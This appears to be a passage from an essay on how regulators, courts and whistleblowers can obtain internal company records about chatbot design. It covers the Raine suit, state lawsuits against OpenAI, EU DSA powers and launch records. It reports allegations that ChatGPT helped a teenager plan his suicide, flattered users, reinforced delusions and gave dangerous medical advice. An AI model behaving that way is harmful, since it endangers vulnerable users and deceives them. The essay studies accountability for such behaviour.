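In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and helped him plan his death (Claims Journal, 2025). In the complaint, they quote his chats, which the family found on his phone, and allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They later added a claim that OpenAI had weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm to keep people engaged.

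OpenAI expressed sympathy but denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it and that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. The transcripts can settle some of this, including how often ChatGPT suggested help and what else it told him. Only OpenAI's internal papers or its employees could show whether it changed its rules to increase engagement.

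Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state alleges in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. PPC Land's account of the complaint calls sycophancy "a designed feature of GPT-4o" and cites OpenAI's April 2025 statement about the withdrawn update. In that statement, however, OpenAI admitted to a mistake in training. Florida would need evidence like the notes of Zuckerberg's meeting to prove that anyone designed the sycophancy.

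Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14 with separate suits in their own courts. They claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. These are still allegations. If the cases reach discovery, they could produce the first large public collection of documents on how a company chose between versions of a chatbot.

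Until then, the best evidence on OpenAI's internal debates comes from reporters. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who had reported that return visits mattered in choosing the April 2025 update, also described a message sent that October. In it, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told staff to improve ChatGPT by making better use of "user signals", which include one-click ratings.

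Neither message proves that OpenAI rewarded flattery again. The number of daily users can rise because a product gets faster or more accurate, and a company can use ratings carefully. But an investigator can tell from the messages which records to ask for, namely the tests OpenAI ran to meet the 5% goal and the weight it gave to ratings afterwards.

### The European Commission's powers

The Commission can get documents about a designated service without a leak or a lawsuit. Under Article 67 of the DSA, it can ask a company for information or require it by formal decision. Under Article 69, its officials can enter offices, copy records and demand explanations of algorithms on the spot. Under Article 72, it can order a company to explain its databases and algorithms and give access to them. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its yearly turnover for misleading answers and impose daily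 penalties for ignoring a formal decision.

The Commission has mostly used its power to request information. In January 2025, it asked X for internal documents on its recommender and any recent changes to it. It also ordered X to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year, and in January 2026 it issued a similar order for Grok. Preservation orders matter because investigators usually don't learn which decisions were important until long afterwards.

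A missing document can be just as useful. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The European Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over the risk assessment that the law requires before such a launch, and TikTok missed the deadline. The Commission then opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. By August, TikTok had committed to withdrawing them from the EU permanently, without the Commission having to prove that they had made anyone dependent.

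Raids seem to be rarer. Reuters reported that officials searched Temu's Dublin office in December 2025 under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. The Commission based its case on TikTok's addictive design partly on internal data and documents, which it hasn't published. Its powers therefore give it much better evidence than they give anyone else.

### Damning quotations and missing papers

Internal documents can show a company's motives in its own words, but they can also mislead, because employees joke, exaggerate and argue for positions the company rejects. Suppose a company's staff write 20 million messages in five years, and one in 200,000 sounds terrible out of context. That makes 100 quotations, enough for a long complaint, even if the company is no worse than its competitors.

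A good way to avoid this problem is to ask for every decision of a certain kind. Suppose that in 12 of a company's launch decisions, a more candid version of a chatbot drew fewer return visits. If the company still released the candid version in ten of them, one cynical message about the other two would be weak evidence. If it did so only once, the pattern would be strong evidence even without an embarrassing quotation. The questions about each version in the FTC's order work this way.

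Leaks and lawsuits also come late. Haugen's papers became public more than three years after Facebook changed its feed, and the Oakland trial began almost three years after the states sued. Lawsuits also usually require a victim, so a chatbot that made millions of people slightly worse at taking criticism might never lead to one. A settlement can also keep the most important testimony from being heard, as it did in Oakland.

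Companies may also respond to disclosure by writing less down. In September 2025, the Washington Post reported claims by current and former Meta employees that, after Haugen's disclosures, the company's lawyers had advised researchers on how to avoid creating damaging records, for example by wording findings vaguely. Meta denied suppressing research. The next month, a judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect certain messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings on harm to teenagers. Meta called these ordinary legal discussions and said that nobody had deleted any research.

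### Records of launches and protection for whistleblowers

If companies can avoid trouble by not keeping records, the law can require them to keep records. The DSA already makes designated services keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. The AI Act goes further in one respect, because Annex XI requires makers of general-purpose models to document what a model "is designed to optimise for" and their reasons for key design choices, and to give this to the EU's AI Office on request. This duty also applies to companies outside the DSA's strictest rules, such as Anthropic. But it concerns the model, so a company could describe its training fully and leave out the A/B test that decided which version people got.

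A launch record of a few pages could fill that gap. For each version it released, the company would list the alternatives it considered, the metrics it compared, the results for minors, any staff objections and who made the decision. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, such a record would have shown the testers' doubts and the lack of a sycophancy test, which the public learned of only after the update was withdrawn. Companies could still give vague answers, but a signed record is easier to check against other evidence than an unrecorded conversation, and regulators could penalize a company for not keeping one.

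Employees also need protection, because they know things that bland internal documents leave out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company, and they could lose their vested shares if they refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported on it, and its CEO, Sam Altman, apologized.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of the largest AI developers when they report dangers, mainly catastrophic ones such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people. That provision would do little to help an engineer who sees that a new version of an assistant makes lonely users more dependent on it. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would cover reports of violations of federal law and failures to address substantial risks to public safety, so whether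 it protected that engineer would depend on how courts read "public safety". The European Commission has run a channel for anonymous tips about DSA breaches since 2024. A better rule would protect anyone who reports in good faith that a company has misled users or regulators about what it measures or optimizes for. It would need an exception to trade secrecy for reports to regulators, but not necessarily for disclosures to the press.

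### Asking for the papers behind a chatbot

This kind of evidence needs less adapting for chatbots than any other, because it concerns people's decisions rather than the system's output. A memo that sets a target for daily users means much the same whether the product ranks videos or writes replies. An investigator can read it without opening private chats, inventing a realistic user or worrying that the model will recognize a test. The FTC used one set of questions in its order to seven companies, which include makers of feeds, makers of chatbots and several that make both.

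Investigators have to know what to ask for. With a feed, the main records are the ranking weights and the tests of changes to them. With a chatbot, they also include the reward signals, the instructions given to people who rate answers, and the history of the system prompt, for each version. The Commission could demand these from OpenAI once ChatGPT's new duties begin in January 2027, and it would be sensible to order OpenAI to preserve them before then. Most of the training records would be relevant even if the designation covers only search.

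Internal documents reveal less when a company has harmed people unintentionally. Facebook's staff could see from their ranking weights what they were rewarding, but OpenAI's staff knew every reward signal used for the model they released in April 2025 and didn't know how much it would flatter people. OpenAI's files from before the release could be enough to show carelessness, but an investigator would have to test the model to find out how it responded to users.
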